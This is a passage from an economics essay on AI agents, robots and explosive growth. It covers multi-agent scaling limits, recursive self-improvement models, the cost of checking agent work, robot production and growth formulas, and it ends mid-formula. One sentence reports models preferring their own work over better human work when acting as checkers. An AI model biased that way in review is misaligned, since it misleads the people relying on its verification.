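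In most experiments that simply add agents, each new agent contributes less. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), expanding a team from 10 to 20 agents let most models complete more tasks in total, but the agents struggled to process requests and hand in finished work on time. A measure of how efficiently they did this fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In *OSC* (2025), a team's answers beat those of a reference model 72.3% of the time with two agents and 81.4% with six, but only 77.5% with ten. The team of ten exchanged about 50% more text than the team of two.

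*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that performance peaked at four agents in one study and hardly rose beyond five in another, while simple voting without debate gave modest gains up to 40. A system called MACNET used more than a thousand agents. The review describes MACNET's gains as logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents would add the same amount, but Kim and colleagues describe them as logistic, so they would eventually stop.

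None of these experiments comes near a million agents, and most used models that are now a year or more old. Many also gave the agents only a single question or a short exercise. A large software project has thousands of parts that different agents could write, so a short exercise on which performance peaked at six agents is weak evidence about the best team size for such a project. Diminishing returns do carry over, but they set in later when the work is easier to divide.

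### AI researchers who improve AI

These limits matter most for AI research, because agents that do it well could produce better agents, a process the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals and that no company had achieved the full version, in which AI repeatedly helps build its successors with minimal human guidance.

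Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether such a process could speed up without any new chips. Once AI can do all of AI research, better software allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they improve the software again. Working against this, the easiest improvements come first. A simple version of the standard model is

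g = k·E^λ·A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software, and k is a constant. E is research effort, λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. When AI supplies all the researchers and the stock of chips is fixed, E rises in proportion to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

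Past growth offers some evidence of whether λ or β is greater. When people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate, the model implies that software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training models and about four for running them. It finds that this is probably faster than the growth in research effort, so λ/β would be greater than one.

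If the first doubling takes six months, then with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 the second takes 4.2 months and the third 3.0. The times shrink so quickly that the model fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months, which no real process could do. With β = 1.5, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third 12. Forethought expects the fixed compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model to slow progress, but thinks more efficient methods could keep shortening the experiments and the training runs.

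Trammell objects to the standard model's assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion of them. He replaces the model's E with the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current "parallelization technology" can put to use at once. This technology includes software for running teams of agents and simulators that let engineers test many changes side by side. He thinks it has usually improved fast enough that the supply of researchers has been the limit. Copying could reverse that, because the number of researchers could suddenly grow much faster than this technology improves.

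The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than improvements get harder to find, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. The table applies these three cases to the example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, assuming the ceiling limits progress from the start.

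| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of software efficiency | First three doubling times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months | Unlimited growth after about 20 months |
| 1.68 times | 6, 5.0 and 4.2 months | Unlimited growth after about 38 months |
| 1.41 times | 6, 6 and 6 months | Steady growth |

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones start repeating the others' work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

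Trammell also argues that AI researchers may be easier to organise than people. A new instance can start with the same parameters and context as its colleagues, so it doesn't need years of education, and it can read their code and experiment logs directly. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the ceiling. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Developers might eventually train copies to think more differently from one another than people do, although today's copies are much more alike.

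His most persuasive point is that AI research can speed up through better researchers as well as more of them. An agent that is good at choosing experiments might avoid a hundred failed ones, along with the work of dividing and coordinating them. A limit on how many researchers can be useful would then matter less, though each improvement in judgement may still need a round of training and testing.

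Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Yet by then AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to Faisal. This combination is roughly what one would expect if human work or the wait for experiments limited the overall speed of research.

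Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, was more positive at the end of November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal notes that the *Financial Times* interview gave no figure for how much the technique had helped, and that "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation. Earlier in the month, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents controlled only a slice of the compute for training the next generation.

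Both accounts could be accurate, because four variants of one generation can appear in quick succession without the underlying research moving much faster. The October report deserves more weight because it is a formal assessment of the question, while Kavukcuoglu has to justify the nearly $205 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is spending on AI infrastructure this year. But AI's share of the coding was rising so quickly in September that the report's finding may not hold for long.

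### Checking the results

The people who remain involved in DeepMind's research also guard against mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this kind of checking will limit growth once agents can do most tasks cheaply. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience.

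The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Firms can safely use agents for tasks that are cheap to automate and to check. Where checking costs too much, a firm may still gain by using agents without checking the results, particularly if other people bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. By contrast, a flaw in the plan for a new factory might go unnoticed for years.

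If checking a piece of work takes a fraction v of the time a person would need to do it, one full-time reviewer can keep up with 1/v workers. A reviewer who needs six minutes to check an hour of work can keep up with ten workers. If all 100 million knowledge workers in the United States reviewed full-time at that rate, they could check the work of a billion workers. The chips shipped through 2027, running a cheap model, could supply the hours of eight billion workers, eight times what those reviewers could check.

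Agents could also do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the checkers share the workers' blind spots. Experiments by Kim and colleagues support part of that warning. Teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold when nothing checked their work, compared with 4.4-fold when a central AI coordinator did. The coordinator cut the amplification by about three quarters, but many errors remained.

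Extra checkers help less if they are copies. Suppose agents make mistakes in 5% of tasks and each checker catches nine mistakes out of ten. If the checkers' errors are independent, one checker reduces the rate to 0.5% and a second to 0.05%. But if 1% of tasks contain a flaw that every copy overlooks, the error rate stays above 1% however many copies check the work. Epoch AI's staff also observed models preferring their own work to better human work, which can only make this worse.

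A different kind of check doesn't have to share the blind spot. Whether a program passes a test or a bank balance matches the ledger doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The cost of verifying such work can fall with the cost of compute, so the limit on human checking in Catalini and colleagues' model seems too strict here. A firm can also check a random sample instead of everything. The limit is more convincing for work whose quality shows only later, or when it is hard to know what the client wanted. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect large gains if society invests in better verification tools.

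Catalini and colleagues also warn that the supply of people who can check agents' work could shrink. Accountants learn to spot a suspicious entry by making thousands of ordinary ones, usually in their first few years. If agents take over the ordinary entries, firms have less reason to hire beginners, and fewer people gain the experience to supervise the agents later. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Meanwhile, senior staff who record their expertise as training data help to automate their own jobs.

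### Firms, insurers and licences

Firms may have to reorganise before they benefit much from large numbers of agents, even if the agents' work is good and easy to check. The first central power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories gained little in productivity from electricity until the 1920s, after their owners had replaced the single steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. A law firm that adds a thousand agents to its present organisation will mostly increase the amount of work waiting for partners to review. To use the agents well, it has to separate drafting from judgement, write down its unwritten procedures, and decide which documents need a partner's approval.

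The agents also need access to data. A company's records are often spread across separate systems with permissions meant for individual employees, and privacy law or a client's contract may forbid sharing them. An employee can ask a colleague for a missing file, but an agent needs access granted in advance. Giving every copy broad access would save time but carry considerable risk, because the copies share the same weaknesses.

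Catalini and colleagues expect insurance against losses caused by agents to become one of the scarce and profitable services in an economy full of them. But copies of one model are harder to insure than human workers because they can all fail at once. If each of 1,000 human accountants has a 1% chance of making a costly mistake in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If 1,000 copies of one model have a 1% chance of sharing a fault in a year, the average is the same, but the insurer may see no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. It would need much larger reserves or would have to limit how many copies of one model it covered.

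Licensing can limit agents more directly, because in many professions only a licensed person may do certain work. Utah has begun to relax this rule by letting an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

Suppose a state went further and let an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne creams, loosening supervision in stages. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they were issued, and then check only a weekly sample. During the first stage, more copies of the system wouldn't treat anyone faster, because every patient would need the physician's approval. In the last stage, the number of patients could grow much faster than the physician's workload, as long as the sample stayed small.

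A trial of 500 patients is enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of the patients had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 people in a million. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 patients without a serious error. A regulator might accept the smaller trial for acne creams and insist on the larger one for heart drugs.

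Once a regulator has enough evidence, though, copying becomes an advantage again. Each new doctor has to train for years and obtain a licence, whereas the results of a trial of one AI system apply to every identical copy. The regulator could approve a million copies based on that trial, but if it later found a dangerous fault, it would have to stop all of them on the same day.

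## Physical work and how fast robots could be built

AI agents work through computers, so even a million licensed copies of a system that prescribes drugs couldn't lift a patient out of bed. Employers pay people for a great deal of work that can't be done through a computer.

### How much work needs a body

The usual estimate of how much work must be done in person comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who asked early in the Covid pandemic how many jobs could be done entirely from home. They used surveys of what workers in each American occupation do, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, it meant working outdoors every day or if operating vehicles or equipment was very important to it. That left 37% of jobs, which account for 46% of wages because they pay better than average. The other 63% of jobs, with 54% of wages, need someone on site. The share of jobs that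 need someone on site is larger in poorer countries, and in Mexico and Turkey fewer than a quarter of jobs could be done from home.

Whether a job can be done from home is only a proxy for whether software could do it, and it can both undercount and overcount such work. A nurse's job counts as physical, although an AI agent could write up many of her records. Most teaching jobs count as remote, although parents who saw school move online in 2020 may doubt that teaching works well that way.

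Still, the 37% gives a rough upper limit. If agents took over every remote job and the people who had held them moved into physical work, output per person could rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.63, or about 1.6. A larger increase would require machines that do physical work, or ways to make people doing physical work more productive.

### Copying the software, building the body

A robot's control program is as easy to copy as any other software. If one robot learns to pack a new kind of box, its maker can send the updated parameters to the whole fleet overnight. But every additional robot needs its own motors, gears, battery, cameras, force sensors, wiring and metal frame, and someone has to make and assemble them.

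Robots also wear out, so part of each year's production only replaces old machines. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000. The other 190,000 or so, nearly a third of those installed, must have replaced machines that went out of use.

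Robots are also harder to reassign than AI agents. The owner of ten thousand agents can switch them from tax returns to software bugs in a few minutes, but a robot in Stuttgart can't unload a lorry in Osaka. A shop that needs extra robots for three weeks before Christmas has to pay for them to stand idle afterwards or find someone nearby who wants them.

Robots aren't especially expensive, though. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion. Spread over the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, that is about $31,000 each, and grippers, safety fences and programming can easily cost as much again. Humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a person, sell for about $30,000 each. The research company IDC, whose figures the news site IT之家 published in *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*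 (2026), counts nearly 25,000 sold in the first half of 2026 for a little over $740 million. Unit sales were 5.3 times those of a year earlier and revenue only 4.2 times, so the average price fell by about a fifth, perhaps partly because of smaller models.

At such prices, a robot that could replace a worker would quickly recover its cost. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

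### The robots of 2026

Nearly all the robots in factories are arms that weld, lift or place the same kinds of parts in the same spot. The federation expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or 7% a year. China installs 59% of these robots. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These machines do a lot of useful work, but each does a narrow range of it. Hopes of replacing physical workers in general rest mostly on humanoids, because they could use the same tools, stairs and door handles as people.

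Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids exist. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives the federation's 2025 count of about 7,000, which includes wheeled robots but excludes consumer and military ones. The consultancy Omdia expected about 13,000 for the same year, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a low count of 19,100 worldwide and a high count of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The high count comes from a Chinese industry alliance, which has a reason to favor large numbers. The research company Counterpoint's count falls between the two. Its latest figures, reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), are over 16,000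 for the third quarter and over 38,000 for the first nine months.

Sales have multiplied within a year on any of these counts, but very few of the robots do a worker's job. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that 13% of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the half-year went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 machines. Factories probably installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months. More than 60% of the humanoids were used for entertainment, research and collecting data to train other robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit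 or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots.

Companies promise many more humanoid robots than they deliver. The Chinese maker UBTech delivered about 1,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, after raising its target for the year to 5,000 of its Walker S series alone. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 that year. Omdia's count, reported by CGTN (2026), puts Tesla among the makers that shipped between 150 and 500. Forecasters can be as optimistic as manufacturers. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids in 2026. Reaching that total would now take 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times the third quarter's figure. Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000, reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, would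 require only 12,000 in the last quarter.

Measurements of how well humanoids work are scarce, and most come from the makers. Yang reports that robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, are working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that one from Galbot passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March, but gives no speed or error rate for either. Early in 2026, a UBTech executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's newest model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. The American company Figure reported on a longer trial at a BMW plant in 2025. Its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The forearm, where motors and cables have to fit into very little space, failed most often.

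A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day does 56 hours of human work a week. Under AI Frontiers' assumptions, it would pay for itself in 18 weeks instead of six, which most factory owners would welcome. Yet the federation lists the lack of a strong business case among the main obstacles, especially in industry. The most likely explanation is that the robots need supervision. The federation also notes that many humanoids need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. If one person has to watch two robots that each work at 40% of human speed, the firm pays a full wage for 0.8 of a worker's output, so reliability matters more than price at this stage.

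Even the optimistic forecasts of humanoid shipments are small compared with the human workforce. IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April (IDC, 2026). If each of them could work at full human speed for all 168 hours of the week, which no humanoid can do now, together they would do the work of about 3 million people. The world's working-age population grows by that many in five or six weeks.

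### How long a robot economy takes to double

So far, people have built nearly all robots. The argument for very fast growth applies once robots can build more robots, along with the mines, parts factories and power plants needed to make them. The speed of growth would then depend on how long the whole system takes to build a copy of itself.

Suppose a group of factories, with all its robots and suppliers, makes r times its own value in new machines and buildings each year. A fraction δ (delta) of the existing plant wears out each year, and new plant takes τ (tau) years to build before it produces anything. If the owners put all the output back into expansion, the growth rate g satisfies

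g = r·e^(−g·τ) − δ

and the doubling time is 0.69/g. The table assumes that a tenth of the plant wears out every year.

| Time to produce the plant's own value | Doubling time with no building delay | With a one-year delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

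Delays in building matter most for the fastest systems. A two-year delay triples the doubling time in the top row but lengthens it by only about half in the bottom row. A rich country now takes about three years to produce output worth its whole capital stock, but much of that stock is houses and roads, which robots wouldn't have to copy. On the other hand, no country reinvests everything it makes, and selling half the output to consumers would halve r.

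Carl Shulman, who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, expects the fast end of this range or faster. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he assumes AI that matches the best human professionals on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, and robots at least as good as human bodies. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its components, rather than on the number of people. Some living things copy themselves in days, so a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long machines would take.

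Shulman's argument doesn't depend on machines continuing to get smarter. Japan produces far more than Singapore mainly because it has more people and equipment doing similar things. In the same way, doubling the stock of robots, factories and power plants would double output. This extends Trammell's point about chairs to the whole economy. Shulman also argues that billions of times more computing power hasn't already had this effect because computers did only a few of the economy's tasks, so computation became abundant while everything else stayed scarce.

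Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* is more cautious about the first robot factories. It estimates that they could reproduce themselves about once a year with existing physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. Experience would then shorten the cycle. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the first would take 12 months, the second 9.6 and the third 7.7, and ten doublings would take about four and a half years. Forethought expects that, much later, very small machines will copy themselves in days or weeks, again by analogy with living things. A reader objected that this was too slow, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

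The comparison with biology seems to me to be the weakest part of both arguments.

Bacterial growth shows that fast copying is physically possible, but not how fast an industrial economy could copy itself. A bacterium can divide every 20 minutes in a broth that already contains everything it is made of, while a robot factory has to start from ore and also produce furnaces, chip plants and machine tools.

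### Cars, magnets and permits

The early American car industry and wartime aircraft production are better comparisons. American factories made about 4,000 cars in 1900, 181,000 in 1910, 1.9 million in 1920 and 4.5 million in 1929. Output doubled every 1.8 years in the first decade, every 2.9 in the second and every seven or so in the third, as buyers became harder to find. IDC's forecast for humanoids implies a doubling about every ten months from 2025 to 2030, roughly twice the pace of the early car industry. In the Second World War, American aircraft production doubled every year, from about 6,000 planes in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. The government bought everything the factories could make, and carmakers stopped making cars so they could help.

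Both industries grew by drawing workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy, and humanoid makers can do the same for a long time. The world builds about 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid uses similar kinds of parts and costs about as much as a car. If humanoid output doubled every year from the 750,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030, it would match current vehicle output in about 2037. For output to keep doubling after that, the supplying industries would have to double as well, and the slowest-growing of them would limit how fast humanoid production could grow.

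Magnets could be one of the inputs that slow robot production. The strong, light motors in a humanoid's joints use rare-earth magnets, perhaps three kilograms per robot, so 90 million robots a year would need about as much magnet material as the world now makes. China produces most of it, and when it restricted exports in April 2025, Musk said the restrictions were affecting Tesla's robot. New mines could add supply, but the International Energy Agency has found that large mines took about 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Most of that time goes to exploration, studies and permits. AI might shorten the studies, but drilling and digging would still take time. Engineers can also design motors that use fewer rare earths, though these are somewhat heavier.

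Electricity for running the robots looks like a smaller problem. A humanoid that empties a two-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours uses 500 watts, so 90 million would need 45 gigawatts if they all ran continuously. The solar panels installed worldwide in 2024 produce perhaps twice that on average. The smelters and factories needed to build the robots would use much more, and would compete with data centres for power.

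By Shulman's figures, energy use is far below its final limit. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, and people use on the order of 10^13 watts. Harvesting 5% of the sunlight would allow roughly a thousandfold increase, to about a million watts per person. That could run 10,000 robots per person if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Eventually the Earth couldn't get rid of the waste heat. But a thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach it in a decade.

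People in rich countries most readily object that permits would slow construction, since they have watched housing projects wait for years. Shulman replies that China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and that governments will allow more building when the rewards are larger. That is plausible for the world as a whole, because only a few countries need to be willing, and one of them, China, already installs most of the world's industrial robots. It is less reassuring for countries that don't allow the building.

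He also points out that humanity has increased its physical production more than a thousandfold since the days of stone axes. This shows that such growth is possible, but it took thousands of years. His better reply is that the number of builders grows along with what they build, so a thousand times as many robots could build a thousand times as many power plants. This holds only if robots can do practically all of the work, because any share left to people limits the total, as it does for agents.

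Given the delays and suppliers, the first robot industry that can run without people seems more likely to double every one to three years than every few months. Nothing humanoid robots did in 2026 shows when such an industry could begin.

### People as the hands of AI

Agents could raise physical output before good robots exist, by telling people what to do. An apprentice fitting a heat pump might wear a camera and an earpiece while an agent watches, tells her which valve to open next and warns her if she reaches for the wrong one. This would give her much of an experienced fitter's knowledge. Other agents would design the parts, order them and plan the day's route. Warehouse workers already follow spoken instructions from a computer, but only to find the right shelf.

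Forethought argues that AI systems directing human workers, the first stage of the industrial explosion it describes, could multiply physical output tenfold within a few years. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, moving everyone whose job can be done remotely into physical work would multiply the physical workforce by 1.6. Output per worker would then have to rise about sixfold to reach the tenfold increase.

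Gaps of that size exist between countries. A farm worker in the United States produces many times as much as one in a poor country, partly because of better knowledge and organisation. Most of the rest of the difference comes from tractors and other equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't provide. Dexterity is another limit, since a person who knows how a weld should look may still need months of practice to make one. A gain of two or three times in a few years seems more plausible, with the largest improvements where skilled workers are scarce.

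Teleoperation reverses this arrangement, with a person supplying the skill and a robot supplying the hands. It doesn't add a worker, but it lets someone in Manila stack shelves in Tokyo. It also produces recordings that developers can use to train the robot to work alone. When an AI agent guides an apprentice through fitting a heat pump, the apprentice's camera could produce similar recordings. People who do manual work under an agent's guidance may therefore be training robots that later compete with them.

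## Output when AI workers can be bought like machines

Growth theorists usually assume that machines can do every task people are paid to do, a condition called full substitution, and that anyone with money can buy more of them. Agents and robots had not reached full substitution by the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, labour can be accumulated like saws and factories. How fast output grows depends mostly on the price of a machine worker and on what happens if machines can do almost every task, but not all of them.

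### Where Hanson's 45% comes from

Hanson's jump from 4.3% to 45% growth a year comes from a short formula. In his example, 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%, 1% more ordinary computers by 0.02%, and 1% more of all other capital by 0.5%. The population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. While machine workers are still too expensive to buy, steady growth is

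(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

The first bracket adds up the outside sources of growth. Dividing by the second magnifies them, because some of the extra output buys more capital and computers, which raise output again. Once machine workers are cheap enough to replace people, labour's 0.25 moves over to the computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

Human population growth no longer contributes, and nearly all of the 45% now comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stayed constant, the second formula would again give 4.3% (1% ÷ 0.23). This is because Hanson conservatively assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output.

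He also considers a case where people keep some jobs, for example because customers like being served by a human. If people keep a fifth of labour's original contribution, the economy still grows about 31% a year, doubling every 27 months instead of every 18.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, do without falling prices. They hold technology and hardware costs fixed, but assume that twice the workers and twice the capital produce twice the output. Their starting point is the Cobb–Douglas formula, with L now counting people and AI workers together:

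Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α)

The economy saves a share s of its output each year. Investors spend a fraction f of the savings on AI workers, who cost c̄ dollars each, and the rest on ordinary capital. If nothing wears out, and AI workers already far outnumber people, the two stocks grow at these rates:

growth of L = s·f·Y ÷ (c̄·L)

growth of K = s·(1 − f)·Y ÷ K

In steady growth the two rates are equal, which requires K/L = c̄·(1 − f)/f. Putting that ratio back into either line gives

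g = s·A·f^α·(1 − f)^(1−α)·c̄^(−α)

Growth is fastest when f equals α, so at the conventional value of 0.7 investors should spend 70% of savings on AI workers. The result is

g = s·A·α^α·(1 − α)^(1−α)·c̄^(−α)

Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix gives a longer expression for the middle terms, but it simplifies to the one used here, which equals 0.54 at α = 0.7. A tenfold fall in the cost of an AI worker multiplies growth by 10^0.7, or about five.

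With a fixed workforce, doubling output took ten times as much capital. When AI workers can be bought like machines, it takes only twice as much of every input, and every input can be bought. Economists call this an AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that capital in such a model has no diminishing returns, so investment can keep an economy growing even without new technology.

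To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use American figures for 2019: 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output. That gives A ≈ 2,337 and growth of about 1,262·s·c̄^(−0.7). Explosive growth, meaning world output rising by 30% a year or more, then requires

c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that saves 20% of its output passes the test if an AI worker costs $15,000 or less. If it saves 40%, the limit is about $40,000.

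Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated the cost at $15,000. They assume that an AI worker runs on a $30,000 H100 and needs 10^15 operations a second, the same figure used for the brain in the counts of digital workers. But the figures in their footnote don't quite give $15,000. A chip that runs at 40% of 4 × 10^15 operations a second can support 1.6 such workers, so each costs about $19,000, or $37,500 if we include the $30,000 per chip they allow for energy. At a saving rate of 20%, growth would be 26% with the lower cost and 16% with the higher one. Both rates are above those of China's best years but are not explosive by their definition.

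Wear makes a larger difference. The main calculation treats it as negligible, although the footnote has the chip lasting only three years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if 30% of chips and capital wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40% instead of 20% to grow just as fast. Applied to a range of costs, their formula gives:

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if 20% is saved and nothing wears out | If 20% is saved and 30% wears out | If 40% is saved and 30% wears out |
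|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 13% | Stock shrinks | Stock shrinks |
| $15,000 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 35% | 100% |
| $1,500 | 151% | 121% | 272% |

At $15,000 per worker, predicted growth ranges from explosive to none, depending on how long the hardware lasts. At $5,000, it is explosive in every column.

Hardware has become cheaper since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, or 2.2 times as much after three years. That would cut the price of the $15,000 worker to about $6,800 and that of the $37,500 worker to about $17,000. If 20% were saved and nothing wore out, growth would be 52% or 28%, respectively.

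Those figures still depend on a guess about the brain. A second estimate can start from the number of agents that chips actually run. If spending on AI chips and data centres is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year, the total for 2025 to 2027 is about $3.3 trillion. Li's count of agents seems to imply about 33 million GB300-equivalents for the same years, so each chip costs roughly $100,000, including its share of the building and power supply. At one to five frontier agents per chip, an agent costs $20,000 to $100,000.

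Measured by hours worked, each agent replaces 4.2 full-time workers, so the AI equivalent of one worker costs $4,800 to $24,000 and growth is between 22% and 67%. But the survey of OpenAI's staff implied that an agent did only half a researcher's work. At that rate, the equivalent of one worker costs $40,000 to $200,000 and growth is between 5% and 15%. These growth rates assume that 20% of output is saved and that the hardware doesn't wear out. The price of hardware in 2026 is therefore somewhere around the threshold, but nobody can say whether it is above or below.

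The formula applies only when AI workers can do everything, so it does not show that growth of 30% was available in 2026. Many AI workers would also need robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave out their cost. A $30,000 humanoid robot for every worker would exceed the $15,000 limit even without the cost of chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection about who would consume the extra output. If the human population doubled, the world could double its output by doing everything twice, with each person as rich as before. Extra AI workers don't consume in the ordinary sense, so their output has to make each human richer, which might require better goods as well as more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this would slow growth if AI did little for research, but they point out that the richest people in any country already consume many times what the average person does, and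 raising everyone to that level would need no new inventions. That seems right for housing and healthcare, but not for things in fixed supply, such as flats overlooking a particular park.

### When more workers also mean more ideas

So far A has stayed fixed. If AI workers can also do research, the stock of ideas grows along with the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations:

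Y = A·K^β

growth of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

K now stands for everything investors can buy, including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. I is spending on research. λ means the same as in the formula for AI software, and φ, like β in that formula, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Over the long run, 1% more research spending raises A by λ/φ per cent, and growth accelerates if

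λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ ≈ 0.32 for the American economy from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research each gain in productivity had required. If β is 1 and investors double the number of AI workers, the machines and the research budget, output doubles immediately. Better ideas eventually raise it by a further 25%, since 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25. The economy then produces 2.5 times as much from twice the inputs, so the next doubling takes less time. If β were only 0.68, the same investment would eventually double output, and growth would stay steady.

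Growth accelerates more gradually than the word "explosive" suggests. With λ = 1, the growth rate rises by about 18% each time output doubles. An economy that started out growing at 30% a year would take about seven years to reach 60% a year. If extra researchers mostly repeat one another's work, λ is lower and growth accelerates even more gradually.

Automating production matters more than automating research in most of these models. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed them, find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

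### Tasks that more AI cannot replace

The main objection is that AI may never fully substitute for human workers, or may do so only very late, and that even a small shortfall could matter a great deal. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), drawing on William Baumol's observation that as factories became more productive, the services that hadn't improved took up a growing share of spending. In later slides, Jones (2025) writes that growth depends less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

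Whether a bottleneck task holds back the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. For two equally weighted inputs, X₁ and X₂, the usual formula is

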